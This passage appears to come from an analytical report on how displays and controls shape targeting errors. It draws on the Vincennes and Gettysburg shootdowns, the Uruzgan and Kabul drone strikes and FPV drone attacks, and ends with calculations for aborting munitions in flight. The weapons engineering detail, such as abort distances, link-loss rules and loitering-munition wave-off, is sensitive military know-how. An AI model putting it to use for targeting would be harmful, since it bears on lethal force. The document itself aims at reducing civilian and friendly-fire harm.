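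Altitude mattered because a descending aircraft looks more like an attacker. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. Smaller readouts on individual consoles showed it, and the tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily, reaching 13,500 feet when the missiles struck. Yet the sailor coordinating track information reported over the voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. These reports began 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. The captain's air-warfare adviser repeated them without checking the console directly in front of him.

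The inquiry never fully explained the reports of descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what they already expect. The investigators also thought the sailor might have read out the shrinking range and listeners might have mistaken it for altitude. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

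Track numbers may have added to the confusion. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, and a British ship then used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. A *Vincennes* operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner at 445 knots, although Aegis had it at about 385. The inquiry ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone could still have read the data for 4474.

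Rogers also had to interpret the absence of signals from the aircraft. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, but these addressed an unidentified aircraft by its course and speed, and the inquiry's investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency. The ship also detected no fighter radar. An officer on the nearby frigate *Sides* counted that among the reasons to consider the aircraft no threat, but Rogers reasoned that an F-14 can attack with its radar off.

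Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that without the F-14 label the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. His argument is a serious objection to blaming the displays, and it also suggests another cause. Regional guidance told ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so crews applied a hostile label by default and needed evidence to remove it. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance.

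The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed but still recommended changes. It recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen and a way to make the IFF readout follow the selected track. Crowe also recommended a plain "ascending" or "descending" cue and separating vital data from the rest. The IFF change seems the most likely to have helped, because it would probably have prevented the false Mode II code from being attributed to the airliner. A cue on the large screen would have let anyone in the room see that the reports of descent were wrong, but only if they looked away from the gunboat battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported the defence secretary's promise to modify the displays, and the Navy later funded a research programme on decisions under stress.

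### *Gettysburg*: a watch that did not know its IFF was failing

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was directing air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and cruise missiles at the group, and the *Gettysburg* fired on two of the US jets returning to the carrier.

The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little joint training, a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It doesn't mention the equipment faults described in the 152-page investigation report, which the Navy released with heavy redactions and several news outlets have quoted at length.

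In passages quoted by The War Zone, sailors described IFF replies that stayed on the screen after they were out of date, encrypted replies that did not appear at all, and replies that the system failed to match with shared radar data. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times reports an outage that evening from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. The cruiser fired at 11:25 p.m., more than two hours after the network came back, but the investigators also listed a problem with Link 16 position messages among the ship's deficiencies.

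The watch then changed in the ship's combat information centre, the room where the crew directs combat, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Around the same time, a helicopter landing forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The returning jets therefore appeared as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

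The team thought its situation matched the bottom left cell of the table above, with a working IFF and hardly any friendly aircraft in the air. It was much nearer the top right. The team's conclusion followed reasonably enough from two false beliefs, and a warning about the IFF would have corrected only one of them.

The cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles within about a minute. Both crew members of the first F/A-18 ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18 and fell into the sea. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

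At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who monitors the fight for the group's commander, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Only an order within about a minute could have prevented the second launch, so most of the delay mattered only to the third jet and any that followed. The War Zone adds that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. If the strike group could put a "hold fire" flag directly on a track, the crew would not have to hear the order over other voices, but the flag would depend on data links like the one that had been failing.

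Eyer wrote his account before the Navy published its findings and based it partly on unnamed sources, but its details would matter to a designer if they are right. He writes that one operator did receive a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then lost the track when it reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar found the aircraft again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. He also writes that another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. The Office of Technology Assessment described the first problem in 1993: once a radar loses a track and finds it again, it cannot show where the aircraft came from. A display could reduce the risk by marking a new track that appears close to where a friendly one has just vanished.

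Eyer also alleges that the Navy delivered the ship's software with undisclosed faults that delayed IFF replies, Link 16 positions and electronic-warfare reports. Navy officials partly corroborated this, telling The War Zone that the IFF problem also affected other ships and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the accident.

### The friendly-fire losses of 2026

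Two more accidents happened in 2026, during the US conflict with Iran, and neither has yet produced public evidence about displays or controls. On the night of 1 March, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E jets during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. US Central Command's statement the next day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), described the cause as under investigation. It did not identify the weapon or say whether its operators could read the jets' IFF replies.

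On 4 December a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot survived. *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary finding is "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Unnamed people familiar with the accident told Gordon that the other aircraft was probably also an F-16 and that both were defending ships against Iranian missiles and drones. The full investigation is continuing and will need to establish what the second pilot's display showed about the first jet, and whether the pilot identified it by eye, by IFF or by a data link.

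### Displays against training and coordination

Good evidence supports the Navy's emphasis on training. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, a planned ten-day joint exercise had shrunk to two, and the cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes. The investigators also found "multiple data points" from which the crew should have recognized the jets as friendly. They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

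The spread of the IFF fault also supports the Navy's view. More than 30 US warships had taken part in sustained combat, and more of them would probably have fired on friendly jets if the fault were enough by itself. This is only moderate evidence, because a rare accident can happen on just one ship in 30 by chance.

Even so, the official summary leaves out too much. Breaking Defense reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, but the operators on watch could not allow for a fault they did not know about. Better training might have produced a proper handover between watches, but a fault warning beside each track would have reached the new team even if the old one forgot to mention it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its proficiency.

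The accident probably required both kinds of failure. With better coordination, the crew of the *Gettysburg* would have known that jets were still returning, and a better display would have shown them that the lack of IFF replies meant little. The belief that all the jets had landed was probably the more dangerous error, since a crew certain that every friendly aircraft is down will distrust an unknown track whatever its IFF status. A better display could have helped correct that belief too, because the carrier's crew knew which aircraft had not landed and the cruiser's screens could have shown how many were still out.

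## Watching a target by remote video

A drone crew sees the target itself on live video, whereas the crews in the Patriot and Aegis accidents saw only a symbol for the aircraft. Video seems a safer basis for a decision, but it covers a small patch of ground, arrives late and often lacks the detail needed to decide. US crews and analysts watched people for hours in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province in 2010, and again in Kabul in 2021, before strikes that killed civilians. Both times, investigators put more weight on how people interpreted the video than on its quality.

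### What the camera leaves out

Someone aboard an aircraft can hear it, feel it move and look around. Draper and Ruff explain in *Multi-Sensory Displays and Visualization Techniques Supporting the Control of Unmanned Air Vehicles* that the crew of the US Air Force's Predator drone get nearly all their information by sight. Even sudden turbulence reaches them only as a jolt in the picture, which they can miss or misread, and they hear nothing from the ground.

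Video from a single lens also flattens depth. In *Human-Robot Interface*, a review for the US Army, Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006) note that the operator must judge distance from shadows, perspective, overlap and the known sizes of objects. They cite an experiment in which people were worse at identifying objects and keeping their bearings over video than when walking through the scene in person.

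How much of the surroundings the picture shows is a matter of geometry. If the camera is a distance *d* from the scene and has a viewing angle *θ*, the width of ground in view is

*W* = 2*d* tan(*θ*/2).

At 3 km, a 20-degree view covers about 1,060 m and a 2-degree view about 105 m. Zooming from one to the other makes everything ten times larger and removes 99% of the area. Drury, Richer and colleagues, in *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, use the common name for the result, a "soda straw" view. (The formula gives the width across the line of sight. A camera looking down at a slant covers a longer strip from front to back.)

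An operator watching a target at the centre of the 105 m view has only 3.5 seconds to notice a car approaching at 15 metres a second after it enters the picture, and about 17 seconds to notice a child running at 3 metres a second. Zooming out every minute or so helps, but the operator then has to remember one view while looking at the other, and Chen and colleagues cite research on "change blindness" in which people miss differences between successive scenes.

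### How much detail a judgment needs

Engineers have long used the Johnson criteria to estimate how much detail a viewer needs, measured by how many pairs of dark and light lines the camera could resolve across the target. Kintronics' *Detection, Recognition, Identification*, a camera seller's guide, gives the thresholds for succeeding half the time. A viewer needs about one line pair to detect that something is there, four to recognise its type (such as a person rather than a car), and about six to identify it more closely (such as a woman rather than a man).

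Each line pair needs at least two pixels. The table is based on this minimum and gives the widest view in which an operator would succeed half the time, for a person 0.5 m across and a car 1.8 m across.

| | Person, picture 640 pixels wide | Person, 1,920 pixels wide | Car, 640 pixels wide | Car, 1,920 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detect** | 160 m | 480 m | 576 m | 1,728 m |
| **Recognise** | 40 m | 120 m | 144 m | 432 m |
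| **Identify** | 27 m | 80 m | 96 m | 288 m |

At 3 km with the 2-degree view, the sharper camera puts nine pixels across a person, which is enough to recognise a human but not to tell a man from a woman. The coarser camera puts three. In a view just narrow enough for recognising a car, a person standing beside it is two pixels wide. A rifle 5 cm thick is about one pixel wide even in the sharper camera's 105 m view, and so is a shovel handle. *Drone, Inc*, a study by the campaign group CorpWatch, quotes a complaint about confusing the two in a pixelated feed.

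These figures are rough. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the Johnson criteria "fundamentally flawed" because they depend only on the finest detail a camera can resolve, not on how clearly it shows coarser detail. Their replacement metric predicted human performance better. Real observers also use movement, shadows and context, which can help or mislead them.

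"Identify" in the table refers to appearance, but positive identification also requires information that higher resolution cannot provide. A perfectly sharp picture of a man with a rifle does not establish whether he is an insurgent, a guard or a farmer.

### Delay and frame rate

Latency is the delay between an event and its appearance on the screen, or between a command and its effect. Before the operator sees a picture, the drone has to compress, encrypt and transmit it by radio, and ground networks have to carry it to a computer that decodes it. If a satellite in geostationary orbit relays the signal, the trip up and down takes about a quarter of a second at the speed of light. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, gives a typical latency of 0.25 to 1 second each way. Draper and Ruff report several seconds between command and response for early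 Predators flown by satellite.

With a delay of one second each way, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second has moved 1.4 m by the time the picture arrives and 2.8 m by the time a command sent immediately reaches the drone. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second has moved 15 m and 30 m at the same points, and 30 m is more than a quarter of the width of the 105 m view. If the operator places a marker on the image of the vehicle, the marker falls on empty road. The error in position hardly matters for the walker, but someone else may have stepped out of a doorway in those two seconds.

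Even much shorter delays affect fine control. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by MacKenzie and Ware in which people moved a pointer to a target. When the delay rose from 8 to 225 milliseconds, they took 64% longer and made 214% more errors. When the delay exceeds about one second, operators tend to adopt a "move and wait" strategy, giving a command and pausing to see the result. Thirtyacre put 29 fighter pilots through 348 simulated dogfights and scored their final positions from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). A round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered their scores by about 0.4 points in fights that began at high speed. A dogfight changes much faster than most scenes on the ground, so the size of that drop is a poor guide to how delay would affect a drone crew watching a house.

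Performance may also collapse as delay grows. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found in 180 simulated drives that a program steering by delayed video went from reliable to failing as the one-way delay rose from 150 to 225 milliseconds. Unlike that program, people can slow down to compensate, but a crew chasing a moving vehicle may not be able to.

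Operators may trust a late picture if it is sharp. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) had 16 people steer a surgical robot over an imperfect network. For 14 of them, confidence was more closely related to perceived video quality than to perceived delay. Among the clinicians, however, faster work correlated more strongly with lower perceived delay (0.37) than with good video (0.18). This is a small study of surgery, and correlations do not establish cause. It still supports displaying the age of each picture, especially since a frozen feed looks much like live video of a quiet street.

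A data link has limited capacity, so a higher frame rate (more pictures per second) leaves less room for resolution. Chen and Thropp (2007), in *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance*, surveyed more than 50 studies and found strong support for a threshold of around 15 frames a second in many tasks. Kim and Kirollos (2026), in *Effect of simulator frame rate on pilot training for high-speed fighter aircraft*, confirm that the required rate varies with the task. They describe a shooting game in which players scored better at 30 and 60 frames a second than at 3 to 15. By contrast, Chen and colleagues cite a trial of remotely driven vehicles in which two or four frames a second slowed the drivers but did not significantly affect how well they identified targets.

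On a poor link, a crew trying to identify a slow-moving person should probably accept a lower frame rate to keep the resolution. A crew steering towards a moving vehicle needs a higher frame rate, because at five frames per second the vehicle moves 3 m between frames.

### Pointers, maps and predicted paths

One remedy for the narrow "soda straw" view of a zoomed-in camera is to give a second person a wider view. On the Predator, the pilot can watch a wide picture while the camera operator zooms in, but the pilot then has to give spoken directions to anything outside the narrow view. Draper and Ruff tested a pointer in a simulator. The pilot marked a spot on the wide picture, and a line on the camera operator's screen showed which way to turn the camera and how far. This cut the time to designate a target by almost half and reduced mental workload.

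Another approach surrounds the live video with a computer-drawn landscape made from stored map data. Drury and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company to find lost hunters in simulated drone video and mark their positions on a paper map. The landscape helped participants work out where they were looking: their marks were off by an average of 54 mm on the map, compared with 66 mm with video alone. But there is no sign that the landscape helped them notice people, since they missed about three hunters each with either display.

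Air Force researchers reached similar results. *"Picture-in-Picture" Augmentation of UAV Workstation Video Display* reported that surrounding the video with synthetic terrain improved searches for landmarks. *Simulation assessment of synthetic vision system concepts for UAV operations* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2006) found that symbols laid over the video could reduce the time needed to designate points of interest. These aids depend on accurate alignment, since a label 20 m out of place could mark the house next door. The stored terrain data also predate the flight, so they cannot show people who have arrived since.

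Predictive displays compensate for delay by drawing where the remote machine should be now, given the commands already sent. In *Every Move You Make*, Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices drive a simulated robot with a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds. Drawing the robot's predicted path shortened the task and reduced both mental effort and move-and-wait behaviour. A display of when each command would take effect made no measurable difference. The path display works because the software has the robot's commands, but it has no such information about the people on the ground. A similar display could steady a drone's camera or extrapolate a car's course along a straight road, but it could not predict that a child would run out to meet the car.

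### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, three vehicles carrying about 30 civilians were on a main road in Uruzgan province, about 7 miles from a group of US Special Forces and Afghan soldiers. A Predator crew in Nevada had been tracking the vehicles for hours and judged that they held insurgents on their way to attack. The ground commander ordered a strike, and US helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2010) summarises the inquiry, which found that up to 23 people were killed and 12 injured.

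On the video, the vehicles hid most of what their passengers were doing. CorpWatch cites the case as an example of how hard it can be to tell adults from children on such video. According to *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, a detailed reconstruction by Geographical Imaginations, several observers who watched the strike live at first thought the convoy had hit a Taliban roadside bomb. That mistake is easy to make if the helicopters are outside the frame and the video has no sound.

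However, those limits explain only why the crew might have been unsure. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. He called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". The expectation of an attack persisted after the strike. The special operations headquarters in Afghanistan initially refused to report that civilians had probably died, although by then Predator video showed women and children at the scene, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

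Such errors could grow as information passed from the video to the commander. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) explains that analysts at other bases watch the same feeds, while an air controller passes messages between the drone crew and the ground commander. Each time someone describes the video in words, "possible child" can become "child" or be left out. An interface could attach the disputed image and any dissenting reading to the report, so the commander would see that the observers disagreed. This would have addressed part of the problem McHale described, but not the command posts' failings or the gaps in training that the inquiry also found.

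### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bomb at Kabul airport killed more than 180 people, US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours. They believed it carried Islamic State fighters and explosives. They then hit the car with a drone strike that killed ten civilians, including seven children and Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation.

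*Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (Axios, 2021) reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed people loading, driving and stopping, which both aid workers and bombers do, but it could not show what was inside the car.

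A simple calculation shows how long surveillance can make such an error worse. Suppose that observers read each ambiguous act as *L* times more likely from a bomber than from an innocent driver. After *n* such acts, their odds that the driver is a bomber are

odds after = odds before × *L*^*n*.

If the acts are equally likely from either, *L* should be 1, and no amount of watching should change anyone's mind. But if suspicion leads the observers to treat each act as 1.5 times more likely from a bomber, ten acts multiply the odds by 58, raising an initial suspicion of 10% to 86%. These numbers are illustrative, but eight hours of video can seem like proof even when it fits both explanations.

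JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) lists the failure to notice a child right before the strike as one of the errors. The child was visible in the video, so the problem was attention rather than resolution. But Said's reviewers knew the outcome and what to look for, while the strike team was watching the car. Whether spotting the child so late could have saved anyone depends on how quickly the crew could have cancelled the strike.

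Displays could help with both problems. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping earlier images available on the interface so that operators don't have to rely on memory. A crew could then check how many people had entered a courtyard and whether any had left. Displays could also include a log with separate columns for evidence that fits the suspicion, evidence that contradicts it and evidence that fits either reading. Such a log might have made clear how little eight hours of watching had established. No published study has tested either idea in a case like Kabul.

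Said called the strike an "honest mistake" and attributed it to an "aggregate process breakdown" rather than to any one person. He repeatedly warned against generalising from a "very unique" case in which time was short and the threat was high. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* replies that his account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. The Uruzgan findings support that reply, since contrary evidence was discounted there too, 11 years earlier. But two notorious failures cannot establish how often crews misread video. Outsiders also cannot check Said's reasoning, because the full report is classified. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes a separate Central Command inquiry. The newspaper sued to obtain 66 redacted pages of it.

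### First-person-view drones

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that the operator steers by watching video from its nose camera, often straight into the target. Both sides in Ukraine have used such drones in large numbers since 2023. The camera gets closer to the target than a Predator's does, but the picture is often worse. Chen and colleagues note that distance, obstacles and jamming degrade video sent by radio. An FPV drone diving behind trees or buildings can therefore lose its picture in the last seconds, when the operator most needs it. Some newer models lock on to the target and finish the attack without the radio link.

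The operator also has little time to recognise a target. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second and its camera has a 120-degree view and a picture 640 pixels wide. By the criteria in the table, the operator would have an even chance of recognising a person only once the view narrows to 40 m across. That happens 11.5 m from the target, about 0.6 seconds before impact. With a picture 1,920 pixels wide, it happens 1.7 seconds before. Operators often know more than this suggests, because a second drone may be watching or they circle before attacking. In a straight dive with a bad video link, though, the operator has to make much of the judgment before launch.

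Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable keep a clear picture and resist jamming. The Institute for the Study of War cited a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv as observing that Russian forces still relied largely on radio-controlled models because they lacked trained operators. The operator of a fibre-optic drone can still lose the video or control of the drone if a connector is dirty, a Ukrainian technician told the Pulitzer Center.

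ASIS International's *Short Range High Impact Drones* reports United Nations figures for June 2026, when short-range drones killed 89 civilians and injured 588 near the front line, the highest monthly level the UN has tracked since 2022. Poor video could account for some of these casualties, but better video would not protect civilians whom the operator means to kill. *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* (Krikunenko, 2026) describes a case for which poor video is a weak explanation. A video that surfaced online on 4 August 2026 shows a Russian drone pursuing a 52-year-old market vendor in Kherson and exploding near him. The man survived and said he had tried to show the operator the vegetables he was selling, to signal that he was a civilian. Russian channels defended the attack as deliberate and selective, alleging without evidence that he had military links. UN monitors had already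 concluded in June 2025 that operators were attacking civilians who gave no sign of taking part in the fighting, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Drone Operators Are Targeting Civilians on Purpose, UN Finds*.

Krikunenko nevertheless cautions that a camera on the drone does not prove intent, and that investigators must establish what the operator could see and for how long. Most of the public evidence comes from people at the scene of the attack. Truth Hounds' *Killzone* (2025), for example, draws on 39 interviews with survivors and witnesses, who can describe how a drone behaved but not what appeared on its operator's screen. Published footage is better evidence, though a clip recorded on board may be clearer than the picture that reached the operator over a failing radio link. A control station that recorded the received picture, along with its delay and any dropouts, would let investigators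 determine whether the operator could see the target.

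## Calling off a weapon already in flight

An operator who notices a child near the target after launch can still prevent the child's death if the weapon can change course and has enough flight time left. A small propeller-driven munition can pull out of a dive and circle back, but a bomb that steers itself to stored coordinates will usually hit them regardless of what the aircrew sees.

### Ways to stop an attack

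To abort is to cancel an attack. Before launch, that only means not firing. Once the weapon is flying, the operator may be able to wave it off, so that it breaks off its approach and can try again, or recall it, so that it comes back. With other weapons, the operator can divert the weapon to a place where the explosion should hurt nobody, or make it self-destruct in the air. The table shows which of these options each class usually has, though models vary.

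| Weapon | What the operator can usually do after launch | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with a video link | Wave it off; recall it in some models | The link must last into the dive |
| Cruise missile with a data link | Divert it to another target or a safe point | The operator may have no live view of the target |
| Laser-guided missile or bomb | Divert it by moving the laser spot | The flight often lasts under 30 seconds |
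| Air defence interceptor | Make it self-destruct or stop guiding it | Very high closing speed |
| GPS-guided bomb | Usually nothing | The crew sets the coordinates before release |

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it attacks. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 of them and found that makers advertise an "abort/wave-off" capability for most. Israel Aerospace Industries, for example, describes an operator aborting an attack by its Harop and then attacking again with the same munition.

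Recall needs an extra safeguard because soldiers have to walk up to a landed warhead. In Shephard's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions* (2025), a company official describes a mechanical fuze that lets the operator disarm the Rogue 1 munition during or after flight. An indicator then shows when it is safe to approach.

The version of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile delivered in 2004 added in-flight communications (Druce, Grebe and Brewer, 2018, *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet*). Cummings describes a simulated control station for the missile, with a map of all missiles and targets and a time bar showing each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. A Tomahawk can fly for more than an hour, so its controller often has plenty of time to act. Finding out that the situation at the target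 has changed is harder, because a symbol on a map does not show, for example, a school bus pulling up.

### From doubt to a change of course

Suppose the operator of a loitering munition sees someone walk up to the target during the final dive and presses the wave-off control. The ground station radios the command to the munition. AeroVironment's patent *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* describes a munition whose processor checks for this command throughout the dive and switches from homing to searching when it arrives. The aircraft rolls, increases its lift, speeds up its propeller and climbs away, and the operator can then look again and recommit. If no command arrives, the munition keeps homing and hits the target.

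Many missiles cannot turn away from a target once they are close because they have little room to turn. The first claim of a related patent, also called *Multimode Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, covers an aircraft that keeps enough energy and manoeuvrability during homing to turn away. With a propeller, this takes little energy. Lifting a 1.3 kg aircraft by 100 m takes about 0.35 watt-hours, and AeroVironment gives a battery capacity of about 44 watt-hours for a munition of this size. Even if the propeller wastes half the energy, the climb uses less than 2% of the battery.

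A laser-guided missile follows the light reflected from a spot on the target. To divert it, the crew moves the spot to empty ground, which aircrews call "shift cold". If nobody moves the spot, the missile hits the original target. Switching the laser off instead leaves the missile without guidance and makes the point of impact hard to predict.

A crew also needs permission to divert a weapon, which guards against dropping it live on ground that nobody has checked. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), a doctrine manual for air strikes near friendly troops, requires the ground commander to approve a diversion point before launch. The controller tells the aircrew where the point is and when to use it, the aircrew read the instructions back, and the controller confirms the approval. The manual states that "silence is not consent", so a crew that receives no approval may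 not divert the weapon.

The rule creates a conflict for a crew that sees a family enter the target area but has no approved diversion point. A Just Security article argues that the law of war would generally oblige anyone able to divert the weapon to do so if the strike would cause excessive civilian harm and a safer point is available. It quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, under which subordinates should generally be understood to have authority to cancel an attack in light of new information. The article also argues that diverting a weapon towards a place with fewer civilians continues the original attack rather than starting a new one against them. A display could reduce the conflict by marking the approved diversion point on the targeting video before launch and warning the crew if there isn't one.

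### The last useful abort point

The last useful abort point is the distance from the target at which something can still go wrong and leave time to stop the weapon. If *v* is the closing speed, the distance is

*D* = *v* × (*n* + *d* + *c* + *m*),

where *n* is the time to notice the problem, including any delay in the picture, *d* the time to decide, *c* the time for the command to reach the weapon, and *m* the time the weapon needs to move far enough away. The figures below are illustrative.

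| | Slow loitering munition, 40 m/s | Fast missile, 400 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Decide | 2 s | 2 s |
| Transmit | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Manoeuvre | 2 s | 3 s |
| Total | 6 s | 7 s |
| Last useful abort point | 240 m | 2,800 m |

The two totals are similar, but the missile travels ten times as far each second. One of the Joint Chiefs' worked examples gives a Hellfire missile a flight time of 14 seconds. At 400 m/s that is 5,600 m, so the crew could respond only to something that happened in the first half of the flight. If a second person spots the problem and needs five seconds to pass on the warning, the abort point moves out to 4,800 m, and the crew could respond only to something that happened in the first two seconds. The same delay moves the loitering munition's abort point to only 440 m. An interceptor's closing speed includes the target's speed, so an interceptor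 flying at 1,000 m/s towards an aircraft approaching at 250 m/s closes at 1,250 m/s. Even if it could destroy itself half a second after receiving the command, its abort point would be about 5.6 km from the aircraft.

Manoeuvre time depends on how far the weapon must move. With a steady sideways acceleration *a*, moving the impact point by a distance *s* takes

*m* = √(2*s*/*a*).

A missile that can turn at three times the acceleration of gravity (3 g) needs 2.6 seconds to shift its impact by 100 m. A large bomb that can pull only 1 g and must land 400 m away needs nine seconds. According to Just Security, bombs generally turn less sharply than missiles, and a 2,000-pound bomb has to land much further from bystanders than a Hellfire, whose warhead weighs under 20 pounds. A waved-off munition doesn't explode, so it only has to miss. In some versions of the AeroVironment patent, the wave-off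 command must arrive at least two seconds before the closest approach. Turning at 2 g for two seconds would move the aircraft about 39 m off its path, ignoring the time it takes to roll.

A child running at 3 m/s covers 18 m in six seconds, so a child 18 m outside the blast area when the loitering munition passes its last useful abort point can run into danger after it is too late to stop the weapon. The operator should therefore check for people who could reach the blast area before impact, as well as those already inside it.

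A countdown to impact shows none of this. In the table's example, a command sent three seconds before impact is too late for the missile, which needs 3.5 seconds for transmission and manoeuvre alone. A more useful display would count down to the last moment a command can work, then show clearly that the operator can no longer intervene. *Close Air Support* rates communications delay as significant for unmanned aircraft but not for helicopters or crewed jets, so the display should use the delay currently measured on the link. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls for guidelines on when to override a weapon, which could also help operators decide faster.

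An operator supervising several munitions is slower to notice a reason to abort. Bode and Watts report the Polish company WB Group's claim that one operator can effectively control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once. If the operator looks at each of ten video feeds for two seconds in turn, 18 seconds pass between looks at any one of them. At 40 m/s, a munition travels 720 m in that time, three times the abort distance in the table.

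Software could remove the human delay. The AeroVironment patent includes a munition that breaks off by itself when its camera image changes by more than a set amount. But the image also changes when dust blows across the target or when the target appears larger during the dive. A low threshold would cancel good attacks, and a high one might miss a person stepping out of a doorway. Measuring the amount of change also doesn't show whether that person is a child or a second soldier.

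### When no command arrives

A weapon needs a rule for what to do if its link fails. Under one rule it continues unless told to stop, which resembles automatic mode in an air defence system. Under the other it stops unless the operator keeps telling it to continue. (US policy bars weapons under operator guidance from choosing new targets after losing contact, but that leaves open whether they finish an attack already ordered.)

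The military case for continuing is strongest where a failed attack is dangerous. If an interceptor destroyed itself whenever the enemy jammed its link, a jammer would protect every incoming missile. Requiring a weapon to abort when it loses its link also requires frequent transmissions, which an enemy can detect. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (Aljohani, Mukkamalai and Olariu, 2024) proposes a strike drone that communicates only sporadically, partly to avoid discovery, and receives any abort order by satellite. The design assumes that the target group cannot jam US satellites, which would be a poor assumption against a major military power. The drone would also request permission to abort if it detected children near the target, so it would need a default for when no reply arrives.

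The case for stopping an attack when the link is lost is that the situation may have changed since the operator last saw it, and a slow munition can often wait. *DesCert* (2022), on the safety certification of drones, gives a civilian-style example. After three seconds without a signal from the ground station, the drone flies to a preset point, circles and tries to reconnect for five seconds. If that fails, it goes home. It also goes home after three separate interruptions, because they suggest the link is unreliable. A loitering munition could follow a similar rule until its final dive, but in the last few seconds it could only turn away or hit the target.

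A simple calculation helps to compare the rules. Suppose the operator would want to stop 5 of every 100 attacks, and the link fails in 30% of them regardless of whether the target is right. With the continue rule, 1.5 unwanted attacks go ahead on average. With the stop rule, 28.5 wanted attacks break off. If *w* is the share of attacks the operator would want to stop, *H* the harm of an unwanted attack and *V* the loss from a cancelled one, the stop rule is better when

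*H*/*V* > (1 − *w*)/*w*.

Here the stop rule is better only if the harm of an unwanted attack is more than 19 times the loss from a cancelled one. More jamming raises the stakes but doesn't change which rule is better, provided the enemy jams equally under both. However, a stop rule gives the enemy more reason to jam. If half the munitions that break off can reconnect and complete the attack later, the average loss halves and the required ratio falls to about 9.5. The stop rule therefore suits a munition with 20 minutes of battery left much better than it suits an interceptor.

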